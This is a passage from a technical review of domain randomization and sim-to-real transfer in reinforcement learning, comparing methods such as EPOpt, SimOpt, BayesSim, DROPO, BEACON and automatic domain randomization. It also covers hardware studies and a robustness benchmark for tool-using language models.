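Two parameters are easy to search, but the search gets much harder as more are added. Suppose the data narrow each parameter to a tenth of its range. Of 10,000 candidates drawn uniformly, about 100 fall in the right region with two parameters, but only about one does with four. With eight parameters, it would take 100 million candidates to expect one in that region. When only one candidate has significant weight, the fitted Gaussian has almost no spread, however large the real uncertainty is.

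Rajeswaran and colleagues acknowledge that sampling requires more computation as parameters are added. They found that drawing candidates from the current distribution worked quickly and reliably unless the true setting was very improbable under it. In that case, the sampling density has to cover the whole parameter space, which wastes most of the computation.

Changing the sampling density can't correct a prior that gives the true parameter values zero probability. If the prior stops at a mass of 9, the ratio 𝒫/g is zero for a mass of 10, regardless of how much data is collected. A fitted Gaussian would extend past that limit, but its mean and covariance would still come only from candidates within it.

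### SimOpt: matching whole trajectories

*Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (Chebotar, Handa et al., 2018) applied the idea to physical robots with a method called SimOpt. In one task, a robot arm had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole angled at 45 degrees. In the other, a different arm had to open a cabinet drawer.

EPOpt's likelihood requires the simulator to start from each observed state. With a rope, that is impossible in practice, because the cameras don't track how it is bent at every moment. SimOpt instead runs the current policy from start to finish in both the simulator and the real world and measures the difference D between the two recordings. D adds up weighted differences in joint angles and object positions, smoothed over time so that a small delay doesn't dominate. The update from distribution 𝒫_φ to 𝒫_φ′ solves

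$$\min_{\phi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\mathcal{P}_{\phi'}}\big[D(\tau_p,\tau_{\text{real}})\big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{P}_{\phi'}\,\|\,\mathcal{P}_{\phi}\big)\le\delta .$$

The limit δ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps the new distribution close to the one on which the policy trained. The policy might fail in distant domains, and its recordings there would be little help in judging whether the parameters are right. In the peg task δ was 1, so a single parameter's mean can move by at most 1.4 standard deviations per update if the spread stays the same.

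Unlike a Bayesian update, SimOpt doesn't keep multiplying by the original prior, so its Gaussian can move beyond the range the designer first considered likely. It also samples near the Gaussian's current position instead of across the whole space. This made the peg task manageable despite its 35 parameters, which included the compliance and damping of every arm joint and the stiffness of the rope.

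| | Peg on a rope | Cabinet drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of updating before the final test | 2 | 1 |
| Real runs used for updating | 6 | 3 |
| Simulated samples for updating, per round | 28,800 | 192,000 |
| Policy training per round | about 7 minutes | about 22 minutes |
| Success in 20 final trials | 90% | 100% |

The training times are for a cluster of 64 graphics processors, so keeping the number of real runs small again took considerable computation. Before the first update, the peg missed the hole. The other arm reached the drawer handle but pushed on it so hard with one finger that its gripper began to open.

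These are good results on real hardware, with contact and a flexible object that no simulator reproduces exactly. SimOpt may have succeeded without finding the true parameters. Joint compliance and damping partly compensated for each other in the fitted distribution, and the average friction of the drawer handle rose from 0.001 to 2.13. Chebotar and colleagues aimed to match behaviour rather than copy the scene exactly. A friction value that matches the behaviour of one policy can still be wrong for another, as a mass of 9 was for the cart.

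The real-robot experiments compared the updated distribution only with the deliberately narrow initial one. A single simulator with the updated distribution's average parameters might have done as well. The experiments therefore support updating the distribution but don't show how much its spread contributed.

SimOpt also trains on the average return instead of the CVaR, so the evidence from real robots covers only the second half of the EPOpt loop, which updates the distribution over simulated domains.

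### BayesSim and DROPO

Computing the weights in EPOpt requires a formula for the probability of a transition, but many simulators provide only an outcome for each setting. An older technique, approximate Bayesian computation, works without the formula. It runs the simulator with randomly chosen settings and keeps those whose outcomes resemble the real one.

For the cart, the program could pick one of the three masses, simulate a noisy measurement and keep the run if the result lay between 2.3 and 2.5. It would keep about 6% of the runs. Of the runs it kept, 40% would have mass 6 and 60% would have mass 9, which matches the posterior. But if ten measurements all had to match this closely, it would keep fewer than one run in a billion.

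*BayesSim* (Ramos, Possas and Fox, 2019) avoids discarding these near misses. It draws many parameter settings, simulates a trajectory with each, and trains a model to predict a probability distribution over the parameters from the trajectory. Given the real trajectory, the trained model returns an approximate posterior. If the training settings came from a density other than the prior, BayesSim multiplies the result by the ratio of prior to sampling density, as EPOpt does.

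The predicted distribution is a mixture of several Gaussians. For the cart, a mixture can have a peak at each of the two plausible masses, whereas a single Gaussian peaks between them, at 7.8. Ramos and colleagues criticise SimOpt's single Gaussian for this reason. Within each component of their mixture, the parameters are independent, so the mixture needs several components to represent a trade-off between compliance and damping.

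The BayesSim paper reports that policies trained on its posterior were significantly more robust, and easier to train, than policies trained on the uniform prior. This supports using target data, but it doesn't show whether the posterior is better than a well-chosen narrower range. BayesSim's learned model is trustworthy only for trajectories like those it was trained on. If no simulated trajectory resembles the real one because the simulator lacks a mechanism, the resulting posterior is an extrapolation.

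EPOpt and SimOpt both collect new data with each new policy, which may be unsafe while the distribution is still wrong. In *DROPO* (2022), Gabriele Tiboni and co-workers instead fit the distribution to a fixed set of recordings, such as human demonstrations, before training a policy. This approach is called offline domain randomization.

DROPO fits the mean and covariance of a Gaussian over simulator parameters to maximize the probability of the recorded transitions in simulation, without needing the simulator's derivatives. In experiments, it recovered known parameter distributions, and policies trained on the fitted distributions worked despite unmodeled phenomena and transferred directly to the real world. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, report that it outperformed BayesSim and uniform randomization in direct transfer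 on standard benchmarks.

DROPO's likelihood differs from EPOpt's in where the average over parameters comes. Given N recorded transitions, it maximises

$$L_N(\mu,\Sigma)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\;\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)}\big[\mathcal{T}_p(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)\big].$$

Under this objective, each transition may come from a different draw of p, whereas EPOpt assumes that one p produced them all. In the cart example with only three masses and unlimited data at a force of 18 newtons, the objective puts a weight of about 0.35 on mass 6 and 0.65 on mass 9 instead of converging on mass 9, because the mixture fits the measurements better than either mass alone. The spread makes up for some of the model's error, which may help with unmodeled effects, but only if the error shows up in the recordings. With a continuous range of masses, a mass of 7.5 fits the same data perfectly, so the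 spread shrinks to zero.

### When more data lead to the right domain

Fickinger and colleagues prove that offline domain randomization of this form is consistent: as the number of transitions grows, the fitted distribution converges to the true parameters. Weak consistency means that a large error becomes ever less likely. The proof assumes that the simulator contains the true system at some setting p\* and that the state is fully observable. The data must be independent transitions from the real system. Four further assumptions are:

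- Every transition has a probability density below some fixed limit, and this density changes continuously with the parameters.
- The search covers a bounded and closed range of means and covariances.
- Every recorded transition has a density above some fixed positive value under every candidate distribution.
- On the states and actions in the data, only a distribution concentrated entirely on p\* reproduces the true transition probabilities.

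Strong consistency, meaning that the estimate converges with probability 1, also requires a common limit on how fast the log-likelihood can change with the mean and covariance. They show that, given the other assumptions, this holds if the transition probabilities depend smoothly on the physical parameters. They argue that such smoothness is typical even for robots that make contact, since a slight change in friction usually changes these probabilities only slightly.

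A deterministic simulator has no density, so the designer must add noise before the theorem applies. Gaussian noise then violates the third condition, because its density has no positive minimum. Fickinger and colleagues replace that condition with a weaker limit on how often very small densities occur, but only for weak consistency. They also relax the independence condition to allow data from a stationary process, whose statistics don't change over time. EPOpt's loop doesn't meet this weaker condition either, because every round changes the policy and therefore the data.

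Under the theorem, the fitted Gaussian converges to p\* with zero covariance, so training ends up using a single simulator instead of an ensemble. This is harmless if that simulator matches the target exactly. However, the theorem gives no bound on how much data is needed, and with a finite dataset the distribution may narrow around a slightly wrong point.

For a target outside the simulated family, they bound the loss from training on the fitted model by

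$$\mathrm{Gap}_{\text{target}}\;\le\;\mathrm{Gap}_{\text{model}}+4H^2\Delta ,$$

where each gap is the shortfall from the best possible return, H is the number of steps in an episode, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Δ is the largest total variation distance between the fitted and true next-state distributions, which is 0 if they agree and 1 if they never overlap. The proof actually gives a factor of 2 instead of 4. Even so, with 1,000 steps the bound is useful only if Δ is below 0.0005. For the cart, the distance between the truth and mass 6 without drag is 0.45.

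Fickinger and colleagues add that this penalty converges to the best error achievable within the simulator family, but the cart example shows why it need not. Maximum likelihood reduces the error where the data lie, whereas Δ is the largest error anywhere. Data at 18 newtons favour mass 9, but over forces up to 36 newtons, mass 6 has the smaller maximum error, 0.6 compared with 1.4 for mass 9.

### The policy decides what the data can reveal

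The fourth assumption is as much about the data as the simulator. Suppose the designer adds drag to the cart's parameters, so that the true system is inside the family. At a force of 18 newtons, every mass m and drag d with 2.4m + d = 18 fits the measurements equally well. The pairs (6, 3.6), (7.5, 0) and (5, 6) are on this line, and repeating the measurement only locates the line more precisely. One accurate measurement at 36 newtons adds the equation 5.4m + d = 36, which leaves only m = 6 and d = 3.6.

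When the data don't distinguish such settings, Fickinger and colleagues prove only that the estimate approaches the set of indistinguishable distributions, and they don't bound the size of that set. No other method could do better from the same recordings without further assumptions, so a designer who plans to use fixed data should first check which motions the recordings contain.

A policy that gathers its own data can reinforce its own mistakes. With only the three masses and no drag in the simulator, any force below 21.6 newtons that moves the cart produces data that fits mass 9 better than mass 6. A policy that assumes mass 9 applies 18 newtons to get an acceleration of 2. The actual acceleration is 2.4, which increases the estimated probability of mass 9. When a task first requires an acceleration of 4, the policy applies 36 newtons and the cart accelerates at 5.4.

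One surprising measurement at 36 newtons cancels the evidence from about eight typical ones at 18. But after 1,000 measurements at 18, it would take about 125 at 36 to undo the accumulated evidence, so a confident posterior is also slow to correct. The same problem would arise if wear changed the target, which Rajeswaran and colleagues mention as a reason to adapt. A designer could give old data less weight, but the estimate would be noisier.

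EPOpt trains only for return, so a cautious policy might avoid the motions that would distinguish the effects of mass from those of drag. Collecting data with each new policy still concentrates the evidence on the states that the policy visits, where accuracy matters most for it.

### How narrow the distribution should become

Narrowing the distribution makes the training problem easier. Chebotar and colleagues varied a simulated cabinet's sideways position with standard deviations from 2 to 10 cm. The policy learned to open the drawer only at 2 cm. With wider distributions, it became cautious and reached the handle without opening the drawer. Starting from a narrow distribution, SimOpt needed three rounds to succeed with a cabinet 15 cm from its expected position, and five rounds at 22 cm.

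In the peg task, a wide range also included impossible cases, such as a peg too large for the hole or a rope too short to reach it. Such domains are a particular problem for EPOpt.

Narrowing the distribution over simulators is risky because the fit may be wrong. Hopper policies trained on a single mass were brittle, so an update that collapses onto a nearly correct mass could lose most of the ensemble's robustness. All the methods described here tend to collapse in some circumstances. A Bayesian posterior narrows as evidence accumulates. SimOpt minimizes an average of D, which is lowest when all the probability lies on the best-matching simulator, so only the limit on each update and the small number of rounds preserve the spread.

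EPOpt's emphasis on hard domains gives limited protection when the posterior assigns the true domain a low probability. At ε = 0.1, the CVaR objective can multiply a domain's weight by at most 10. After ten measurements of the cart, the true mass, 6, has a posterior probability of 0.018, so its weight in training can reach 0.18. After twenty measurements, its weight can reach only 0.003, so it can have almost no influence on the policy trained at that point.

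A simple precaution would be to mix the posterior with the original distribution. If 20% of the training domains came from the original three equally likely masses, mass 6 would keep a probability of at least 0.067, which CVaR could raise to 0.67. But mass 3 would keep the same minimum probability, although the data have practically ruled it out, and training might have to sacrifice performance for it. Setting a minimum standard deviation for each parameter would be less wasteful when the error is small, but it wouldn't help with an error as large as the cart's.

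The right width for the fitted distribution depends on errors that fitting can't reveal, so the posterior alone can't determine it. Recordings held back from the fit are a better guide, particularly if they include faster motions or heavier loads than the fitting data. If the fitted distribution predicts them badly, the designer should widen it or add a mechanism to the simulator. Neither Rajeswaran and colleagues nor Chebotar and colleagues compared different final widths around the same fitted mean, which would have measured this trade-off directly.

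### BEACON: weighting samples instead of parameters

All the updates so far act on simulator parameters, whereas *BEACON* (Zhang, Qi and Yang, 2026) weights individual training samples by how far they are from the target data. It uses imitation learning, in which a policy learns to reproduce recorded demonstrations without rewards or returns. Many of the demonstrations are simulated, and a few come from the target.

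Each sample is a short window of camera images and robot positions, together with the actions that followed. The policy's own image encoder converts the observations into a list of numbers. A simulated sample's discrepancy dᵢ is its average distance to the nearest target samples in this representation, relative to typical distances among the target samples. The method then learns the policy's weights θ and the sample weights qᵢ together. Leaving out two further terms, it minimises

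$$\sum_i q_i\big(\ell_i(\theta)+\lambda_d\,d_i\big)+\lambda_2\sum_i q_i^2 ,$$

where ℓᵢ is the error in imitating sample i. The total weight is fixed, and target samples have a guaranteed minimum. The first sum moves weight away from simulated samples that differ from the target. The squared term discourages the method from relying on only a few samples, so it addresses the danger of excessive narrowing within the objective itself.

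BEACON also lowers the weight of samples that the policy imitates badly, whereas EPOpt trains on the episodes where the policy does worst. They differ because BEACON treats a large error as a sign that a demonstration may not belong with the target data. A large error could equally come from a useful but difficult demonstration, and BEACON cannot reliably distinguish the two cases.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on a real robot arm that stacked blocks, put away a mug and levered a ball over a ridge in a suitcase. They used 500 simulated and 40 real demonstrations per task. The average scores below include half credit for partly finished mug tasks. The last column is for starting positions outside the region that the real demonstrations covered.

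| Training | Familiar starting positions | New starting positions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated demonstrations only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Real demonstrations only | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Both, in a fixed ratio | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Both, with the best feature-matching method | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| BEACON | 0.79 | 0.56 |

The feature-matching method is meant to make simulated and real observations look alike to the policy. A further test, on simulated block stacking, measured the benefit of using each simulated sample's own discrepancy. By the stricter criterion, the policy succeeded in 60% of attempts with individual discrepancies, 51% when every simulated sample received the average discrepancy, and 37% with a single tuned weight for all the simulated data.

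This is fairly strong evidence for choosing simulated data by their similarity to the target, at least when the domains differ in appearance. The evidence is weaker for differences in physics, because the simulated tests varied only textures and camera position, and the real tests changed appearance and physics together. Zhang and colleagues also note that they have not established a link between their distance measure and the discrepancy in the theory that inspired the measure.

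BEACON needs no likelihood or list of uncertain parameters, so it avoids the search that becomes computationally demanding in EPOpt. However, it can only choose among existing demonstrations. Given evidence of a heavier torso, EPOpt can simulate heavier hoppers, but BEACON would need someone to have recorded demonstrations with them.

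## Transfer to physical robots and to software agents

Rajeswaran and colleagues tested EPOpt only from one simulation to another, so evidence from real robots comes from other methods, most of which share only one part of EPOpt. Training on an ensemble has by far the most hardware evidence. The evidence for reweighting comes from SimOpt's work on two real arms. There is very little evidence for emphasizing hard domains, and the closest test, a real-arm comparison by Mehta and colleagues, used a sampler that searches for unusual behaviour rather than poor performance. SPiDR, a pessimistic form of domain randomization for meeting safety limits, has also run on real robots.

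### Early transfers from randomized simulators

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a seven-joint arm in simulation to push a puck to a random target on a table. They noted that adversarial methods for training robust policies had so far transferred policies only from one simulator to another. Their method maximised the plain average return over simulations with 95 random parameters. For each episode, they drew new values for the arm's masses and damping, the puck's mass, friction and damping, the table's height and the controller's gains. They varied the sensor noise and the time between actions at every step.

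Unlike EPOpt's policy, the one Peng and colleagues trained was a recurrent network, whose memory carries information from one step to the next, so it could in principle push more gently after the puck slid too far. On the real arm it performed about as well as in simulation, without further training, and it tolerated large calibration errors. This is evidence for combining an ensemble with memory, but policies without memory can transfer too. Peng and colleagues mention that Antonova and co-workers had earlier randomized friction and delay to train a Baxter robot to pivot objects in its gripper.

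Percentile selection might have worked poorly on the pushing task. The reward was −1 at every step until the puck was near the target, so almost all early episodes earned the same lowest return. Greenberg and colleagues showed that the CVaR gradient can vanish in that situation. Peng and colleagues got a training signal by relabelling failed episodes as successful attempts to push the puck to where it ended up.

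They also had to choose the parameter ranges in advance. In 2019, Ilge Akkaya and co-workers at OpenAI let the training choose them, in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. Their procedure, automatic domain randomization, works as follows:

1. Each parameter starts with a range that contains a single value.
2. In some episodes, the program sets one parameter to an end of its range, draws the others at random from theirs, and records how well the policy does.
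3. Once there are enough results for that end, the program compares their average with two thresholds. Above the upper one, the end moves outward by a fixed step. Below the lower one, it moves inward.
4. The remaining episodes draw every parameter from its current range.

Automatic domain randomization therefore responds to failure in the opposite way to EPOpt. If a hopper keeps falling at a mass of 8, EPOpt trains more on heavy hoppers, whereas automatic domain randomization doesn't extend the mass range past 8 until the policy succeeds at that mass. This avoids training on domains where the policy cannot succeed. But the final range depends on what the policy can handle, so it may be narrower than the real robot requires. The procedure also tests one parameter's limit at a time, so the policy could still fail with a very heavy hopper on very slippery ground.

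Using a policy trained entirely in simulation, the physical hand solved the cube in 20% of attempts when the scramble required 26 face rotations, and in 60% when it required 15. The policy again had a memory, so the result does not show how much the widening ranges contributed.

### A legged robot that needed no randomization

*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* examines why its Laikago policies transferred without randomization when earlier policies for the same robot and kinds of gait had failed to transfer directly. The paper attributes the difference to the controller's design. The new policies received an estimate of the body's velocity, while the earlier ones relied on raw sensor readings such as joint angles. The motors also applied less torque for a given error in joint angle, at 40 N·m per radian instead of 220.

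To test this explanation, the researchers trained some policies without the velocity estimate and others with a stiffer gain of 160, each with and without randomized mass, inertia, motor gain and delay. They concluded that randomization alone could not make up for the poorer design choices. They also found that randomizing a parameter that caused trouble helped, but unnecessary randomization made policies cautious with little gain in robustness.

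The paper also reports how large a disturbance the unrandomized policies could survive for ten seconds. The simulated figures are averages over three policies per gait, while the real-robot figures come from only one.

| Limit before the robot fell | Trot, simulated | Trot, real | Pace, simulated | Pace, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added mass (kg) | 9 | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| Lowest motor gain (N·m/rad) | 27 | 27 | 23 | 30 |
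| Delay (ms) | 17 | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| Uphill slope (degrees) | 11 | 4 | 13 | 4 |
| Downhill slope (degrees) | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 |

Randomization was unnecessary because the policies could tolerate far more delay and far larger errors in body mass than occurred on the real robot. The real delay was typically under 4 ms, and the manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is typically within 5% of the true value. The paper cautions that more dynamic motions, such as gallops and jumps, may give different results.

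The table also shows that robustness measured in simulation may not carry over to a physical robot, and EPOpt was tested only in simulation. The simulated limits on mass, gain and delay were accurate for the trot. But the pacing robot carried less than half the predicted load, and both gaits managed about a third of the predicted angle on uphill slopes.

### Hardware tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent hardware studies rarely isolate the effect of randomization. Of the four described here, only one tested a policy trained without randomization on the real machine for comparison, and none concentrated training on hard domains.

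The exception is *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (Xu and Tran, 2026), which uses a cart on a short track with a pendulum hinged to it. One policy swings the pendulum up from its hanging position, and another keeps it upright. The balancing policy was trained on a single accurate model and transferred directly. It recovered when someone tapped the pendulum as far as about 14 degrees from vertical.

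Swinging up was harder. The first policy, also trained without randomization, reversed the motor voltage so violently that it broke the cart's plastic wheels in less than two seconds. Xu and Tran then smoothed the voltage with a filter and trained further policies with different amounts of randomization. The randomized policies in this table were trained with a curriculum in which the randomization ranges grew from zero over the first 100 or 500 episodes.

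| Parameters randomized | Swing-ups in simulation with severe noise | On the real machine |
|---|---|---|
| None (two policies) | 82 and 83 of 100 | Failed |
| All, by up to 10% | 88 of 100 | Failed |
| Four, by up to 10% | 88 of 100 | Failed |
| Three motor parameters, by up to 5% | 100 of 100 | Worked |

This result fits the advice to randomize only a few well-chosen parameters, but the evidence is weak. Only one trained policy worked, and Xu and Tran could not train matching policies without randomization or without the curriculum because their script fixed those settings. The number of parameters, the size of the ranges and the length of the curriculum also changed together. The successful policy took 15 to 40 seconds to get the real pendulum stably upright, whereas in simulation it came close to upright in about two seconds.

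One of their failures also matters for methods that select episodes by return. A policy trained on four random parameters without a curriculum never swung the pendulum up in simulation, yet its average return was about −910. The version trained with the curriculum succeeded in every noise-free test but had a lower average return, about −1,330. The reward evidently penalised the effort of swinging up more than the failure to do so. With such a reward, EPOpt would train on the successful episodes and discard the failed ones because their returns were higher.

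Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, combined a learned policy with a conventional controller. Their test bench imitates a car's powertrain, including backlash, the small gap between gear teeth that causes a shock when it closes. They designed the conventional controller from a simple model with nominal parameter values. The policy learned to add a correction to that controller's output in a simulator that varied two masses, three damping coefficients and the gap by up to 50%. They trained five policies for each learned method and ran all of them on the bench. The table gives the average tracking errors. The second test also used a different target motion.

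| Controller | 5 mm gap | 7.5 mm gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.739 | 1.119 |
| Learned policy alone | 0.400 | 0.546 |
| Conventional controller alone | 0.263 | 0.369 |
| Both together | 0.234 | 0.361 |

The randomized policy on its own had an error about 50% higher than the conventional controller's. Adding the learned correction to the conventional controller lowered the error by 11% in one test and 2% in the other. No correction learned without randomization was tested on the bench, so it is unknown whether randomization contributed to this gain.

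The simulated results show more clearly that the correction helps in difficult domains and slightly increases error in ordinary ones. Over 100 random parameter settings, the conventional controller alone had a lower average error than the combined controller, 0.65 against 0.70. Over all 256 combinations of extreme values, the combined controller had the lower error, 1.09 against 1.67. A small ε had a similar effect for the hopper, although the correction was trained to maximise the plain average.

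Yonezawa and colleagues also prove that the correction cannot make the system unstable, because its output has a fixed maximum. At worst, it enlarges the region in which the system settles. The proof assumes that the mismatch between the bench and the nominal model stays bounded. But a wrong damping coefficient causes a force error that grows with speed, so the assumption holds only if speeds stay moderate, which is part of what a stability proof should establish.

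The other way to use an ensemble is to let the policy infer which domain it is in. In *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to summarise recent motion and gave this summary, the context, to the policy. They compared three ways to train this network: to estimate the true simulator parameters, to help another network predict the next state, or only to improve the policy. The baseline was domain randomization without context.

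The task was to push a box to within 3 cm of a goal with a real robot arm. Training cycled through 400 simulated settings of the box's mass and two friction coefficients, with equal time for each, and a harder version also varied the box's centre of mass. Each method had three trained policies, and the real tests covered 12 combinations of box and surface, with five attempts at each. The average success rates on the real robot were:

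| Policy | Mass and friction vary | Centre of mass also varies |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 69% | 32% |
| Context estimates the parameters | 71% | 33% |
| Context predicts the next state | 78% | 48% |
| Context improves the policy | 78% | 31% |

When the real robot's centre of mass varied, only one of the three context-aware methods clearly beat the baseline, and the other two had lower average returns than the baseline. One method trained policies to use whatever context helped, and one of its three policies had failed even in simulation, which lowered its average. Iannotta and colleagues still conclude that context-aware policies consistently beat the baseline on the real robot. All the policies trained on randomized domains, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of randomization.

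EPOpt never gives the policy the physical parameters, which may lower its returns. In a simulated pendulum task with random gravity, length and mass, a policy that received the true values had an average return of −384, compared with −575 for one that did not. Training harder on the pendulums with the lowest returns would not give the policy this information.

Some studies compare policies trained with and without randomization in simulation, then run a different experiment on hardware. *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) trained a simulated quadrotor to balance a pendulum. Varying the quadrotor's mass, inertia and motor response by up to 10% during training raised the average return on randomized test episodes from 440 to 643. The nine real flights tested path following instead, with an average position error of 20 cm, and did not compare the two kinds of training. PolySim's humanoid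 test also lacked such a comparison.

### Language models that use tools

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) apply domain randomization to software agents, in which a language model answers requests by calling tools (functions such as a database search). The language model is the policy. It observes the request and a list of available tools, and its action is a tool name with arguments. Models are usually trained and tested on clean requests with tools that always work, whereas real users make typos and real services fail. Zhou and colleagues treat this difference as a reality gap.

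They took 199 tasks from five existing benchmarks and altered them in 22 ways, each based on a documented software fault or a published study. The last column gives the typical loss of accuracy across 21 models, in percentage points.

| Group | Perturbations | Typical loss |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typing errors in the request; reworded requests, tool descriptions or parameter descriptions | Under 5 |
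| Action | Five kinds of duplicate tool with the same name as the correct one; a similar but wrong tool | 10 to 20 |
| Reward | Misleading text about cost or response time, each combined with three ways of naming the tools | About 40 |
| Transition | The first call returns a timeout, rate limit, login error, server error, garbled data or a notice that a parameter is no longer valid | About 30 |

Larger models were not reliably more robust. In one family, the version with 32 billion parameters lost 51 points under reward perturbations, while the version with 8 billion lost 43. Most of the models were small and open, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

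ToolRL-DR trains a model with 3 billion parameters using an existing reinforcement learning method that rewards correct tool names and arguments. Zhou and colleagues changed only the training data, replacing about 4,000 clean examples with perturbed ones drawn uniformly from the 16 types of observation, action and reward perturbation. They left out transition errors to test whether robustness would carry over to them. This is ordinary domain randomization, without selecting hard cases. The table shows accuracy in per cent, then the loss for each group in points.

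| | Original model | Trained on clean examples | Trained on perturbed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean tasks | 60.8 | 63.8 | 64.3 |
| Accuracy on perturbed tasks | 39.0 | 40.4 | 46.3 |
| Loss, observation | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Loss, action | 19.5 | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Loss, reward | 44.6 | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Loss, transition | 23.7 | 31.5 | 23.1 |

Perturbed training improved accuracy on perturbed tasks by about six points over clean training, without reducing accuracy on clean tasks. Zhou and colleagues are most surprised that it closed 27% of the gap on transition errors, since the training included none. They attribute this to persistence. After clean training, the model failed 808 of these tests, 380 of them because it gave up without making another call. After perturbed training, it failed 702 and gave up in about 240.

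A less surprising explanation is that perturbed training may have avoided teaching the model to give up, without making it much more persistent than it was at the start. The original model lost 23.7 points to transition errors before any of this training, almost the same as the 23.1 points it lost after perturbed training. Clean training raised the loss to 31.5 points, and supervised training on clean examples raised it to 57.7. The confidence intervals are also wide, about seven points either way for each loss, and they do not cover variation between training runs.

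Another test is closer to EPOpt's experiment with the omitted torso mass. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on only observation and action perturbations, then tested it on reward perturbations. Its accuracy was 23.0%, compared with 18.8% after clean training and 30.3% when an equally large training set also included reward perturbations. Training on the other two types therefore gave a bit more than a third of the improvement that training on all three did.

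The software perturbations differ from the physical ones in several ways. A hopper's mass can take any value between 3 and 9, and hoppers with similar masses behave similarly, which gives some reason to expect success between the sampled values. The 22 software perturbations are separate edits that don't lie on a scale, so success on duplicate tool names implies little about an error that is not on the list. The "reward" perturbations change the text that the model reads about its tools, not the reward, so in EPOpt's terms they belong with the observations. A software agent can also read what went wrong in an error message, whereas the hopper's policy isn't given the torso's mass.

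The target is artificial as well. The same procedures generate the training and test perturbations, except for the transition errors, which occur on the first call in every affected task. Documented faults show that such errors occur in real software, but not how often, so the average accuracy does not estimate how an agent would perform in use.

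## Where the robustness fails

EPOpt sometimes fails because its training goes wrong. Domains in which no policy can succeed may dominate the worst fraction, the posterior can converge to the wrong parameters, and with A2C the method never succeeded on four of six tasks. Even when training finds the best policy for its objective, that policy can still fail in the target domain.

### Domains that need different actions

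Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and at each step the policy goes left or right. In domain A, going left earns a reward of 1 and going right earns nothing. In domain B the rewards are swapped, and the two domains look the same. A memoryless policy, which acts only on what it currently observes, goes left with some probability q in both domains. Its expected return is 100q in domain A and 100(1 − q) in domain B, and one of these is at most 50. Choosing left or right with equal probability at every step gives an expected return of 50 in both domains, which is the most a memoryless policy can guarantee.

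A policy that remembers a single result does far better. It goes left once, keeps going left if that is rewarded, and otherwise goes right from then on. Its return is 100 in A and 99 in B. The advantage grows with the number of domains. With ten domains and ten actions, where each domain has a different correct action, a memoryless policy can guarantee an expected return of 10, while a policy that tries each action in turn until one is rewarded gets at least 91.

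Selecting hard domains can turn a policy that always goes left, with a worst return of 0, into one that chooses left or right with equal probability. But because EPOpt's policy has no memory, no value of ε raises the worst return above 50. How much this matters depends on how strongly the domains conflict. For the hopper the conflict seems small, since the policy trained on varied torso masses lost almost no performance at any of them. The conflict was larger in the simulated pendulum task of Iannotta and colleagues, where a policy that received the true parameters did much better than one that did not.

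Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) make the general argument in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. Because many different environments are still consistent with the data after limited training, they model the test environment as a random draw from these environments. The draw is made at the start of the episode, stays fixed until the end, and is hidden from the policy. They call this problem an epistemic POMDP, a partially observed Markov decision process in which the hidden part is whatever training left uncertain. If the prior is right, a policy's expected return in this problem equals its expected return at test time.

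Training on an ensemble is a partially observed problem with a hidden p that stays fixed for the episode, so known results about such problems apply. The best policy generally needs memory, because everything that has happened in the episode is evidence about the hidden domain. The best memoryless policy generally has to be random.

The best policy may even take actions that are wrong in every domain. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot looking for the otters in a zoo. The robot has learned to read the map of each training zoo perfectly, so using the map is the most reliable method there. Looking through every window works 95% of the time in any zoo. In a new zoo, where the robot may misread the map, looking through the windows can be the better choice.

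In another of their examples, a program has to name the item of clothing in a picture and loses one point for each wrong guess until it gets the answer right. Suppose it rates "shirt" at 80% and "coat" at 20%. If it always answers "shirt", there is a 20% chance that it never finishes. With memory, it can try "shirt" and then "coat", losing 0.2 points on average. The best policy without memory chooses labels at random, each with a probability proportional to the square root of its rating, here 2/3 and 1/3. This policy eventually finishes but loses 0.8 points on average, four times as many as the one with memory. When Ghosh and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on this task, it repeated its wrong answers indefinitely.

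Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere is a poor substitute, because the policy should be random only where it is uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues prove that general-purpose methods that do this can perform arbitrarily worse than the best policy. Their algorithm, LEEP, trains several policies on overlapping samples of the training levels, penalises each for differing from the combined policy, and uses the combination. In 2021 it beat ordinary PPO on unseen levels in three of four video games and matched it in the fourth. The combined policy has no memory, so this is evidence for randomness in the right places rather than for memory.

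Evidence for memory on real hardware is more modest. The context-aware policies of Iannotta and colleagues use a second network to infer the domain at run time, and the best of them outperformed the baseline on the real pushing task. The approach assumes that some setting of the simulator comes close to the real dynamics. If the simulator lacks a mechanism, the network has not been trained on its effects and may output an unusual mass or friction instead. It also outputs a single estimate with no indication of confidence. Iannotta and colleagues mention other work that represents the estimate as a distribution, so that the policy can act cautiously while the estimate is uncertain.

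Memory also helps only when the policy has time to use what it observes. If a wrong action ends the episode in the left–right example, the first action is a guess and no policy can guarantee an expected return above 50. A robot that falls in its first second has no time to adapt either, so a response that works tolerably in most domains may be more useful than the ability to adapt. A designer can also combine robustness with adaptation, as Greenberg and colleagues do with a meta-learning method that trains an adaptive policy on the tasks where it does worst.

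### Within the limit in simulation, over it in reality

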